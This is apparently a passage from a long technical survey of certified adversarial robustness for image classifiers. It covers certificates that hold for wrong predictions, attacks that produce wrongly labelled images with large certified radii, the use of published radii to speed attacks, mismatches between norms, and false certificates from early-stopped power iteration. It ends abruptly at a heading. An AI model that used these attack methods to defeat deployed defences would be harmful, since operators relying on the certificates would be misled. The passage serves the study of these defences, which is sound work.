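A wrong prediction can be certified even if classifiers are often unsure when they make mistakes. An unsure classifier has a small margin, which gives a small radius, so certified mistakes may be rare in practice. There is some evidence that confidence is lower on mistakes, at least for robust models. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) compared 71 pairs of robust and ordinary models and found that the ordinary ones were overconfident when wrong, while the robust ones were generally less confident. But confidence isn't a certified radius, and a tendency across many images doesn't guarantee that any particular wrong prediction will have a small one.

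A count by Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looks like much stronger support. They study patch attacks, in which the attacker can replace everything inside a small square of the image, as a sticker on a road sign would. The defence they examine makes many copies of an image and blanks out a different window in each, so that every possible patch lies inside at least one window. If all the copies of a clean image get the true label, no patch can cause an error without triggering a warning, because the copy whose window covers the patch still gets the true label, which differs from the wrong label of the attacked image.

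Among 8,751 ImageNet images that the network misclassified, only one met the condition for this certificate. The condition requires the true label on every copy, so a misclassified image can meet it only if blanking out any of the windows corrects the mistake. An image that the network gets wrong in the same way on every copy, which is the stable error at issue, fails by definition. The low count therefore doesn't show that wrong predictions rarely earn certificates.

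Two earlier defences, ViP and PatchCensor, use the predicted label instead. They certify an image when every copy gets the same label as the image itself, which guarantees a warning if a patch changes the prediction. In Zhou and colleagues' data, for patches covering 2% of the image, 37.9% of misclassified images meet this condition, or roughly 3,300 images instead of one.

These images make up 6.6% of the test set, while correctly classified images with the same certificate make up 69.3%. About 8.7% of the certified predictions are therefore wrong, half the 17.5% error rate over all images. The objection is right that a certificate is evidence of correctness, but some certified predictions are still wrong.

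The count of one and the 37.9% don't carry over directly to norm balls, because both come from one network and from a certificate that guarantees a warning, whereas a margin certificate guarantees an unchanged prediction. For smoothing, a rough indication comes from Cohen and colleagues, whose ImageNet classifier, using 10,000 noisy copies per image at σ = 0.25, abstained on 1% of images and predicted the wrong class for about 30%. Under the version of the radius formula that uses the runner-up's votes, each of those wrong answers has a positive radius, because the wrong class has more votes than any other. Many of these radii may be tiny, so the share that would pass at a useful perturbation budget is probably well below 30%.

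A stricter check can remove many of the certified errors, but it triggers more warnings on correctly classified images. Zhou and colleagues propose a defence that also issues a warning when the network's confidence on any copy falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the share of correct answers among images without a warning rose from 91.3% to 97.5%, but the share of correctly classified images that triggered a warning rose from 16.0% to 48.6%.

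## Certificates issued for attacked inputs

A deployed system has to certify the inputs it receives, even those an attacker has already altered. An attacker can therefore deliberately cause it to certify a prediction that is wrong but stable.

### From the received input back to the original

An attacker moves an input x a distance d = ‖z − x‖, so the system receives z instead. A certificate of radius R at z proves that F(u) = F(z) for every input u within R of z. If d ≤ R, x is one of those inputs, so F(x) = F(z) and the system gives the same answer it would have given without the attack. That answer is still wrong if the classifier was wrong about x. If d > R, the certificate does not prove anything about F(x).

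Suppose the inputs are points on a line, and a classifier predicts class A below 3 and class B above it. The original is at 2, so its true class is A and its radius is 1. An exact certifier would give these results for four attacked versions:

| Received value | Distance moved | Prediction | Certified radius | Does it reach back to 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.4 | A | 0.6 | yes |
| 2.6 | 0.6 | A | 0.4 | no |
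| 3.5 | 1.5 | B | 0.5 | no |
| 6 | 4 | B | 3 | no |

At 2.6 the prediction is still correct, although the certificate there can't prove it. At 6 the attacker has moved the input far past the boundary, and the wrong prediction has a certified radius three times as large as the correct one had.

Certified balls around inputs with different predictions cannot overlap. If an attack changes the prediction by moving the original input x to the received input z, the distance d between them must satisfy d ≥ R(x) + R(z), where R is the certified radius at each input. A larger radius for a wrong answer therefore requires a larger change to the input.

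The operator sees R(z) but not d, so they must assume a budget ε for the attacker to use the certificate. They accept a prediction if R(z) is at least ε and abstain otherwise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes this as the standard use of a certificate. With randomized smoothing, the system must also draw its noise after the attacker has chosen the input.

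This rule can make the operator reject correct predictions under attack, which certified accuracy on clean data doesn't show. With a budget of 0.8, the original input at 2 passes because its radius is 1, but an attacker can move it to 2.8, where the radius is only 0.2 and the operator will reject a correct prediction. When an input moves by d, a margin certificate with a global L loses at most d of its radius, so an input needs a clean radius of at least 2ε to be sure of passing after an attack with budget ε. If attackers have a budget of 36/255, the largest *LipNeXt* network's predictions stay correct on at least 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images, but only the 68.6% certified at 72/255 are sure to keep a certificate that the operator will accept.

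### When the way back is different

The proof relied on distance being the same in both directions, but some perturbation sets lack this symmetry. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, consider inputs made of zeros and ones, where the attacker may turn a limited number of zeros into ones and a different number of ones into zeros. Suppose the attacker may add up to three ones and remove up to one, and uses both limits in full. Restoring the original input then requires removing three ones and adding one, which exceeds the limit on removals. A certificate at the received input with the same limits therefore doesn't cover the original.

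The certifier needs the inverse ball, the set of all originals from which the attacker could have produced the received input. In this example, swapping the two limits gives the inverse ball. If an attacker can only insert words into a text, the inverse ball consists of the texts formed by deleting words from the received one. For ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls, the inverse ball is the ball itself, as it is for edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions together.

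A designer can also avoid the inverse ball by working forwards from clean data. Conformal prediction, the subject of Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's paper, returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It includes every label whose score passes a threshold, which it sets using clean, labelled examples. There are two ways to keep the guarantee when an attacker may have altered the input:

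- At the received input, replace each label's score with an upper bound on its value anywhere in the inverse ball.
- For the clean examples, replace the true label's score with a lower bound over the ordinary ball, and set the threshold from those bounds.

Both methods tend to return larger sets of labels. Unlike a certificate for one prediction, their guarantee is about the true label. It holds on average over future inputs, and only if the attacker stays within the ball.

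### Large radii on altered images

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, were the first to show that an attacker can obtain a wrong prediction and a large certified radius together. They altered images in ways that were large in ℓ2 distance but smooth enough to look natural. In their opening example, a smoothed classifier certified the original photograph with a radius of 0.13, then mislabelled the altered one and certified it with a radius of 0.24. The mean radii over their test images were:

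| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images had larger radii on average, but on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels the radii were clearly smaller. Part of the reason may be that they tried only ten wrong classes per ImageNet image to save computation.

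The effect isn't peculiar to smoothing. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 networks with certificates from interval bounds, which involve no sampling. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, nine small networks on average gave a correct, certified answer on 28% of natural images and a wrong, certified answer on 33% of altered ones. (For 2/255 the paper is inconsistent. Its text gives about 15% for the altered images, while its table implies about half.)

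These changes were very large compared with the radii. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) asked whether smaller changes would also work. For each ImageNet model and noise level, they took 100 images that the model classified correctly and certified. They tested three smoothed defences: a single ResNet-50, an ensemble of three, and DensePure, which removes the noise with a diffusion model before a transformer classifies the image. The attacker had full access to the model and could make changes with an ℓ2 size of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

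Their attack succeeded on nearly all the images against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, compared with about 40% for the 2020 attack. Its success rate against DensePure at the same noise level ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the size of the change. The radii on the altered images were close to or above those of the originals for the single network, but smaller for the ensemble at σ = 1.0.

When the attacker accepted any wrong class, Vo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the image was no longer certified as its original class, even if the classifier abstained. The targeted results are clearer evidence because success required the image to be certified as one particular wrong class. Targeted attacks on the ensemble succeeded on over 80% of images at σ = 0.25 but on far fewer at higher noise. In a side test on 20 images at σ = 0.5, the targeted attack never succeeded with changes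 of size 2 and succeeded on 30% of them with changes of size 10.

Some failed attempts still made the classifier abstain, which might be enough for an attacker who only wants it to stop answering. At σ = 0.5, targeted changes of size 2 made the single network abstain on 84% of images, compared with 8% at each of the other two noise levels.

One of the published images had a certified radius of 0.40 before the attack and 1.23 after a change of size 4. The 2020 attack needed a change of 13.28 to give the same image a radius of 1.14. Vo and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies per certificate, and 1.23 is the largest radius that 1,000 copies can give at σ = 0.5. If they used that noise level, the classifier gave every copy the same wrong label.

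Both certificates are consistent with the theorem. A change that alters the prediction must be larger than the sum of the two radii, and the change of 4 is larger than their sum of 1.63. Vo and colleagues state that the certificates remain correct, and Ghiasi and colleagues had noted the same about theirs. The same rule limits smaller attacks, so a change of size 2 to this image could not have given a wrong answer a radius above 1.60.

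A change of size 4 can be inconspicuous. Shifting one colour value by 8 brightness steps in 16,000 pixels, about a third of a typical ImageNet input, produces a change of that size. But the evidence that people overlook such changes is weak. In a user study, workers compared images from the two attacks and picked the newer attack's image as more natural 58% to 74% of the time, depending on the size of the change. The study didn't measure how often people notice that an image was altered.

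### What a radius reveals about tampering

Clean and attacked inputs can both have certificates, but a certificate still limits what an attacker could have done. If an input has a certified radius of 1.23, any attack that changed its prediction must have moved it by more than 1.23. Cullen and colleagues therefore go too far in one respect when they conclude that a certificate provides no information about whether anyone has attacked the input.

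A small radius could also be statistical evidence of tampering if attacked inputs usually had smaller radii than clean ones. Cullen and colleagues say this may happen, since adversarial examples tend to lie close to decision boundaries, but they call it a heuristic without theoretical backing. Results from Ghiasi and colleagues support that caution. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, a small radius would have been weak evidence of an attack, but on CIFAR-10 at the same noise level, the attacked images had larger radii than the clean ones. Treating small radii as suspicious would also give attackers a reason to aim for large ones.

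Cullen and colleagues also say that the only reliable, actionable information is the absence of a certificate, which seems too strong. An incomplete certifier fails to certify many robust inputs, so a missing certificate is a reason for caution but poor evidence of an attack. A certificate is also actionable if the operator has reason to believe that the attacker's perturbations stay within a given budget.

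### Publishing the radius

An attacker can also use a certified radius. No adversarial example lies within that distance of the original input, so a search can skip that region. Once the attacker has found an altered input with a wrong label, they can move it back towards the original by up to its own certified radius without losing that label.

In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) built an attack based on this idea and compared it with standard attacks on smoothed classifiers. The table gives the median size of the successful perturbations and the share of images attacked successfully.

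| Dataset | σ | Size, using radii | Size, PGD | Success, using radii | Success, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 91% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 1.26 | 1.46 | 96% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.14 | 2.05 | 63% | 82% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.43 | 3.42 | 52% | 91% |

On CIFAR-10 the perturbations were 10% to 14% smaller, and finding them took 25% to 40% as long. The medians cover only successful attacks, and on ImageNet the new attack failed on many images that PGD could change. The images it did change may have been easier, so the much larger gains measured on ImageNet may be inflated. The comparison is also between whole attacks, so the radii may not explain all of the difference.

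The certificates remained valid under attack. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the new attack's perturbations were typically 56% larger than the certified radius, compared with 72% for PGD. Knowing the radii helped the attacker find smaller perturbations, but none within the certified radius.

Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates confidential. Hiding the radius alone would achieve little, because anyone who knows σ and the class probabilities can calculate it. Likewise, anyone who knows L and the scores can calculate a margin certificate. The system would therefore have to release only the predicted class, and its users would lose information about which predictions to rely on. Secrecy also doesn't help against an attacker who has the model, which is the kind of attacker Vo and colleagues assumed.

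### What would make a budget credible

Defenders of certificates can reply that none of this undermines the certified protection. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction does not change if an attacker stays within ε in the certified norm. They also accept that partial protection improves security, but they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences. The remaining disagreement is about whether anything keeps the attacker within ε.

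The altered images can look natural even when the changes are many times larger than the certified radii. This weakens the usual argument that an attacker must keep a change small for it to go unnoticed. An operator could raise the budget to 4, but would then have to reject every image, because even 100,000 noisy copies give a radius of at most about 3.8 at σ = 1.0, the highest noise level in these experiments.

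Cullen and colleagues add that a radius means little unless you know how the data are spread out. A ball of radius 2 might contain every other sample in a dataset or none. Comparing radii with the distances between real inputs would help an operator judge whether a budget is large or small for the task, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from exceeding that budget.

A budget is more credible when something outside the classifier enforces it. For example, a service that lets users change at most five words of a fixed document can check that limit itself, though the check covers only attacks through the service's own form, not attacks on the stored document. Certifying against such a budget can still be hard. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a smoothed classifier of news articles, counting each changed token (a word or part of a word) as one edit. They report certificates for 89.3% of articles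 at one edit, but only 14.6% at five.

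## Perturbation sets that are too small or too large

Enforcing a budget protects a system only if the certificate covers every change the budget allows. Most certificates cover a ball in a single norm. That ball can be too small to include the changes that occur, or so large that it includes inputs with a different true label.

### Converting between norms

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If an attacker changes every value by a, the change has an ℓ∞ size of a and an ℓ2 size of √3,072 × a, or about 55.4a. An ℓ2 certificate with radius 36/255 therefore guarantees protection against ℓ∞ changes only up to about 0.65/255, less than one brightness step. At the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can make changes with an ℓ2 size of 1.74, about 12 times the certified radius.

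An ℓ∞ certificate doesn't cover ℓ2 attacks. A certificate of 8/255 holds even if all 3,072 input values move by 8 steps of 1/255 at once. An ℓ2 budget of 36/255 rules out that change but lets an attacker move a single value by 36 steps, so neither set of perturbations contains the other.

Cullen and colleagues give the general rule. For inputs with d values, an ℓp certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓq radius of

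r × min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)),

where 1/∞ counts as 0. The two terms come from two extreme kinds of change. A change to a single value has the same size in every norm, which gives the 1. A change of a in all d values has an ℓp size of d^(1/p) × a and an ℓq size of d^(1/q) × a, which gives the other term. From ℓ2 to ℓ∞ the factor is 1/√d, and from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 it is 1. Beyond the converted radius, some changes lie outside the certified ball, though the prediction may still hold for them.

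Converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius loses more as the input gets larger. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is about 1/388 of the ℓ2 radius. Even the maximum ℓ2 radius from randomized smoothing, about 3.8 at σ = 1.0 with 100,000 noisy copies, guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 2.5/255.

An ℓ∞ budget converts to a much smaller ℓ2 radius if attackers can change only a few values. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* certifies a detector only against changes to features that a remote attacker sets directly, such as packet counts. One of its datasets has 14 such features, so covering an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 takes an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 × √14, or 0.187. In one test, certified accuracy fell from 76.2% at a radius of 0.05 to 69.4% at 0.187. The certificate doesn't cover changes to features that an attacker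 can influence only through sustained behaviour, such as average flow rates.

### Attacks from outside the ball

Lai and colleagues used AutoAttack to attack their ℓ2-certified CIFAR-10 networks in both norms. The medium network has 81.1% clean accuracy and the large one 81.6%.

| Network | Attack budget | Largest ℓ2 size of the attack | Certified accuracy at that size | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
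| Medium | ℓ2, 36/255 | 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| Medium | ℓ2, 72/255 | 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% |
| Medium | ℓ2, 108/255 | 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% |
| Large | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 111/255 | at most 42.5% | 68.8% |
| Large | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 443/255 | not reported | 21.0% |

The large network's certified accuracy at 36/255 is 70.6%, far above the 21.0% in the last row. The ℓ∞ attack could make changes 12 times larger than that certificate covers, so the gap doesn't mean the certifier is broken.

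A network certified in one norm can still be robust in another. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the large network kept slightly more accuracy than the 65.8% that Lai and colleagues quote for a network trained for ℓ∞ certification. At 8/255, the networks trained for ℓ∞ did much better than the large network, with about 35% accuracy.

In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) made a similar comparison using certificates instead of attacks. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for one norm or for both, then certified each network against several kinds of change, with budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 1.0 for ℓ1. The column for all three norms counts images certified under all of them.

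| Trained for | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | All three norms | Rotation up to 10° | Rotation up to 2° with shear up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 27.8% | 33.2% |
| ℓ2 | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 0.0% | 36.6% | 0.0% |
| Both, summed losses | 51.3% | 23.9% | 34.0% | 21.4% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| Both, their full method | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 26.3% | 34.2% | 39.6% |

The zeros mean that the verifier proved no images robust, but some may still be robust. For the ℓ2-trained network, the verifier certified 36.6% of images against rotations of up to 10°, but none against much smaller rotations combined with a slight shear. The network may be fragile to shear, or the bounds may have become too loose once rotation and shear could vary together.

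To certify against rotations, a verifier bounds the angle and proves that the prediction stays the same for every rotation of the image within that bound.

Stickers and other patches lie even further outside the usual balls. *CertMask* (2025) certifies CIFAR-10 classifiers against square patches covering 0.4% or 2.4% of the pixels (2 × 2 and 5 × 5 squares). An attacker who controls a 2 × 2 square can move each of its 12 values across the whole brightness range, so the change can have an ℓ2 size of up to √12, or about 3.5. For a 5 × 5 square the limit is about 8.7. These limits are about 25 and 61 times the ℓ2 budget of 36/255. However, a patch certificate doesn't cover a faint change spread over the whole image.

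Ordinary camera noise can fall outside the certified ball. If the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness step in every value, its ℓ2 size on a CIFAR-10 image is about 55/255, which is larger than the ball's radius of 36/255. Classifiers usually tolerate that much random noise, as the EEG decoder did with noise far larger than its attack budget, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

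Comparisons across norms are easy to misread. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) plot certified ℓ2 accuracy beside accuracy under ℓ∞ attack and attribute the gap at large budgets to the mismatch of norms. But their tables for chest X-rays give clean accuracies of at most 81.6% for the certified models and 89.5% for the attacked one, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same model. Their proof also assumes that a stack of blocks can at most double a distance, although each block can double it. Two such blocks can multiply a distance by four, so the certified radii may be too large.

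### Units and preprocessing

A budget of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing where in the system it applies. Many image classifiers subtract the average brightness from each pixel and divide by the standard deviation, which is roughly 0.25 for photographs with pixel values from 0 to 1. A pixel change of 8/255 then becomes a change of about 32/255 at the network's input. If a certifier proves a radius r for the network alone, the guarantee for the original pixels is only about r/4, so an evaluator who overlooks the normalization would overstate every radius by a factor of about four.

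If each colour has its own standard deviation, converting with the smallest one is safe. If the system computes the standard deviation from the input itself, as the EEG seizure detector did, no fixed conversion exists, because a perturbation also changes the divisor.

The meaning of an ℓ2 budget also depends on image resolution. Enlarging a 32 × 32 image to 224 × 224 by repeating pixels replaces each pixel with 49 copies, so any change to the small image becomes seven times larger in ℓ2, although it looks the same. An ℓ2 budget of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 therefore corresponds to about 1.0 on ImageNet. Using 36/255 for both makes the ImageNet test much less demanding, because it allows only much smaller visual changes.

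The safest approach is to count preprocessing as part of the classifier and state ε for the input before preprocessing. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* does this for steps such as clipping impossible values. However, its budgets are in normalized units, where each feature runs from 0 to 1, so the same number can represent very different changes in the features' original units. For a port number between 0 and 65,535, a change of 0.05 is about 3,277 ports, but a real attacker can often choose any port.

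The mismatch is worse for the on/off flags in a packet header, which are either 0 or 1. The paper lists these flags among the features that attackers set directly. It notes that a budget of 0.15 is too small to push a flag past the rounding threshold of 0.5, and concludes that the certificate is conservative for flags. But this also means that the certified set contains no packet with a changed flag, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who changes even one.

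### When the true label changes

If an attacker can edit a handwritten 3 until people read it as a 5 without leaving the certified ball, the classifier will misclassify the edited image.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study such inputs, which they call invariance-based adversarial examples. The original input x has a correct prediction, and the altered input x′ satisfies three conditions:

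- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
- The prediction is the same for x′ as for x.
- The true label of x′ is different, and x′ still has a recognizable label.

An invariance-based error occurs when a perturbation changes the true label but not the model's prediction, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. The usual robustness scores count this error as a success because evaluators apply the original label to every input in the perturbation ball.

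Tramèr and colleagues looked for these examples in MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which networks withstood large perturbations. Their automated method for the ℓ∞ norm worked as follows:

1. Take a test digit and collect training images of other digits, choosing pairs that look convincing, such as a 1 and a 7.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize those images slightly, which doesn't change what they show.
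3. Find the version closest to the test digit and blend the test digit towards it as far as the budget allows.

A variant for the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, also discarded changes that weren't needed to alter the digit. The researchers made 100 images for each budget this way. One of them also edited 50 random test digits by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a label other than the original.

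| Budget | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Labelling errors can't explain these rates, because all the labellers agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits and over 90% agreed on each of the other two.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network, published by Zhang, Chen and colleagues in 2019, that had a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images for that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human label only 63% of the time (60% according to the Tramèr paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-made images, it matched the human label 12% of the time.

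These percentages depend more on the altered images than on the network. The network almost never changed its answer, so it agreed with people on roughly those images where the alteration had failed. That was 100 − 37 = 63% of the automated ones and 100 − 88 = 12% of the hand-made ones. Any classifier whose predictions stayed constant throughout these balls would have scored about the same. Fifty images is a small sample, but they came from random test digits, so most MNIST digits probably have a neighbour within 0.4 that people read as a different digit. The proof of 87% is correct, but it assumes that every image in a ball has the original digit's label, and some don't.

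### How a classifier can be too robust

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can set every pixel to 0.5 and turn every image into the same grey square. A classifier whose predictions never changed within this budget would have to give every image the same label. With ten equally common classes, no classifier's robust accuracy could exceed 10%.

Even when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.4, a classifier can still have high certified accuracy because MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white. The attacker can raise a black pixel to at most 0.4 and lower a white one to no less than 0.6, so a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white recovers these pixels exactly.

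MNIST labels are meant to record what people see, and people don't round pixels when they read. The classifier's answer is therefore wrong, even though rounding would recover the original digit. The same answer would be correct if the task were to recover a hidden black-and-white pattern. The norm ball stays the same across these tasks even though the true label changes.

Tramèr and colleagues explain how such a classifier can also do well on test data. In a simplified version of their example, each input has two values. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign defines the true label. The second is 1 or −1, and in the dataset it nearly always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the second value is right on nearly every test input and withstands any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1. But a perturbation of just over 0.5 can reverse the sign of the first value, which changes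 the true label. At a budget of 0.99, the classifier has almost perfect robust accuracy against the original labels and 0% against the true labels after the perturbation.

MNIST has features of this kind. For example, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether a digit is an 8, and an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.4 need not change that number. People wouldn't count bright pixels to recognize an 8.

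Training for robustness made the problem worse in the experiments. Among the automatically generated images at a budget of 0.3 that people labeled differently from the originals, an undefended network agreed with people on 33%, while a network trained against PGD at that budget agreed on none. This comparison used only about 20 images, but agreement also fell as the training budget grew across a series of networks. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, though networks trained for large budgets still agreed with people less often than the undefended one.

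### Why no radius is exactly right

The difficulty arises even with well-chosen budgets. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different label. Pixel norms are far from aligned. In one of their examples, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19 replaces a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is barely visible.

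Let ε* be the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different true label. If the distance isn't aligned at that input, some inputs with the same label are further away than ε*. A certificate with a radius below ε* doesn't cover those inputs. A certificate with a larger radius covers an input on which the classifier must be wrong, and it may still miss some of the inputs with the same label.

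A better distance would solve this, but finding a perfectly aligned one is as hard as the original task. Given an aligned distance, one could store a single example of each class and give every new input the label of the closest example. That label would always be correct. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 for two inputs with the same label and 1 otherwise.

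This result implies that no perfect perturbation set is easier to specify than the task itself. Imperfect sets, such as small balls and limited rotations that don't change the label, can still be useful.

### Small radii on natural images

The problem affects some budgets still in use. Melis and colleagues follow recent practice in using ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Jiang and colleagues report 92.1% certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.3, yet hand edits within that budget changed the label of 26% of digits. If that rate holds for the whole test set, at least 18% of the digits have a certificate that covers an image people read as something else.

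For photographs, the evidence suggests that today's certified balls are much more likely to be too small than too large. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 makes a cat look like a shower curtain, noise of 25/255 reliably misleads people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and changes of 32/255 turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. These changes are two to four times the larger CIFAR-10 budget. The usual ℓ2 budgets are even less likely to be too large, since the change that replaced the goldfinch was about 135 times as large as 36/255.

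Patches are an exception. A patch covering 3% of a photograph, the largest size that *CertMask* tests on ImageNet, can hide a small object completely. If the label refers to that object, an unchanged prediction is no longer clearly correct.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that even small budgets do harm, because networks trained for ℓ∞ budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. But the test images differed from the originals by 0.3 or more, so they were outside the balls those networks were trained for. The result suggests that robust training can have harmful side effects, but it doesn't show that a certificate at 0.1 covers the wrong labels.

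### The defence of norm balls

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) give the fullest defence of norm-ball certification in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They acknowledge the complaint that norm balls are too weak a model, because real attackers needn't stay inside them, and too strong, because few attackers can set every input value freely. They reply that robustness in a small ball is a minimal requirement, because a classifier that changes its answer when nobody can see a difference in the input isn't fit for security-critical use, whatever other attacks exist.

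They also argue that nobody can write down a formal definition of when two images mean the same thing. A second network could measure the similarity, but an attacker could fool both networks at once, so a certificate that relied on the second network would be unsound. Tramèr and colleagues start from a similar point and conclude that robustness in norm balls "may be inherently futile" as a route to withstanding arbitrary adversarial examples. The two conclusions are compatible if the ball is small, because robustness within it can be necessary without being sufficient.

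Papers disagree more sharply about whether the true label can change inside the ball. Mangal and colleagues prove that accuracy under attack can't fall below certified accuracy, assuming that differently labelled inputs are at least 2ε apart and that the true label stays constant within ε of every input. They call these assumptions mild and cite evidence that standard datasets satisfy the first.

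That evidence doesn't establish that labels stay constant. The separation condition concerns only inputs that occur in the data, and the altered digits don't occur in MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even an infinite supply of its centred, straightened digits might not contain them. A dataset can therefore pass the separation test even if people would label some images inside the balls differently. The study by Tramèr and colleagues tested the assumption directly by showing altered images to people.

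Cullen and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers can make changes outside the certified ball, and that many certified radii are too small to exclude even imperceptible changes. They recommend designing certificates for the specific threat, such as using edit distance for text, and covering several kinds of attack together. Their argument counts against treating a norm certificate as a general security guarantee, though it doesn't refute the claim that small-ball robustness is a minimal requirement.

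Mangal and colleagues also call norm robustness the "bedrock" of other kinds of robustness. Certifiers for rotations use the same methods with a budget on the angle, and training for norm robustness can improve robustness to other changes. Experiments by Jiang and colleagues partly support this. Average certified accuracy over three tests with geometric changes was 12.2% for the ℓ2-trained network, 28.1% for the ℓ∞-trained network and 34.9% for the network trained on the sum of both losses. Training for both norms also raised certified accuracy against 2 × 2 patches by up to 16 percentage points compared with training for one norm.

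The benefit extended to text, where robustness was tested with attacks because the language model couldn't be certified. Under an attack that replaces words with synonyms, a model trained for both norms kept 28.4% accuracy on short film reviews, compared with 16.8% and 15.2% for models trained for only one norm. Norm robustness evidently helps against other attacks, but the model trained for both norms still got more than 70% of attacked reviews wrong, so it needs a defence designed for word substitutions.

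## When the certified function is not the one that runs

Most of the certificates discussed so far were true, even when they applied to a wrong answer or covered the wrong inputs. A certificate can also be false, meaning the running program gives a different prediction somewhere inside the certified ball. The usual causes are an L that is too small, rounding errors, and bugs in the certifying code.

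### Stopping power iteration too early

Power iteration, the usual way to compute a layer's operator norm, approaches it from below. A 2-by-2 matrix is enough to show the danger.

Let M = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first value and leaves the second alone, so its norm is 2. Each round replaces a vector v with MᵀMv, and the estimate is ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. Suppose M is the whole network. It then gives the input (1, 0) the scores 2 and 0, and the nearest tie between the classes is 0.894 away. Starting from v = (1, 10), the estimates and the resulting certified radii, 2/(√2L), are:

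| Rounds | v | Estimate of L | Certified radius at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 10) | 1.015 | 1.394 |
| 1 | (4, 10) | 1.189 | 1.189 |
| 2 | (16, 10) | 1.777 | 0.796 |
| 3 | (64, 10) | 1.982 | 0.714 |
| Exact norm | | 2 | 0.707 |

The first two radii are false because the input (0.1, 0.5) is only 1.03 away, and its scores of 0.2 and 0.5 put it in the other class. After two rounds L is still too small, but the radius happens to be true because the √2 allows for a worse case than this matrix can produce. If the iteration started from (0, 1), the estimate of L would stay at 1 forever.

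*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) notes that people usually choose enough rounds to make the estimate accurate, and that five were enough in one earlier study. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) uses 100 rounds before certifying. More rounds reduce the error, but it remains on the unsafe side.

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It replaces M with MᵀM n times, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes n more square roots. For this matrix it gives 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001 for n = 0, 1 and 2. Stopping early therefore gives a looser bound, but always a valid one.

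### Two mistakes in a certifier

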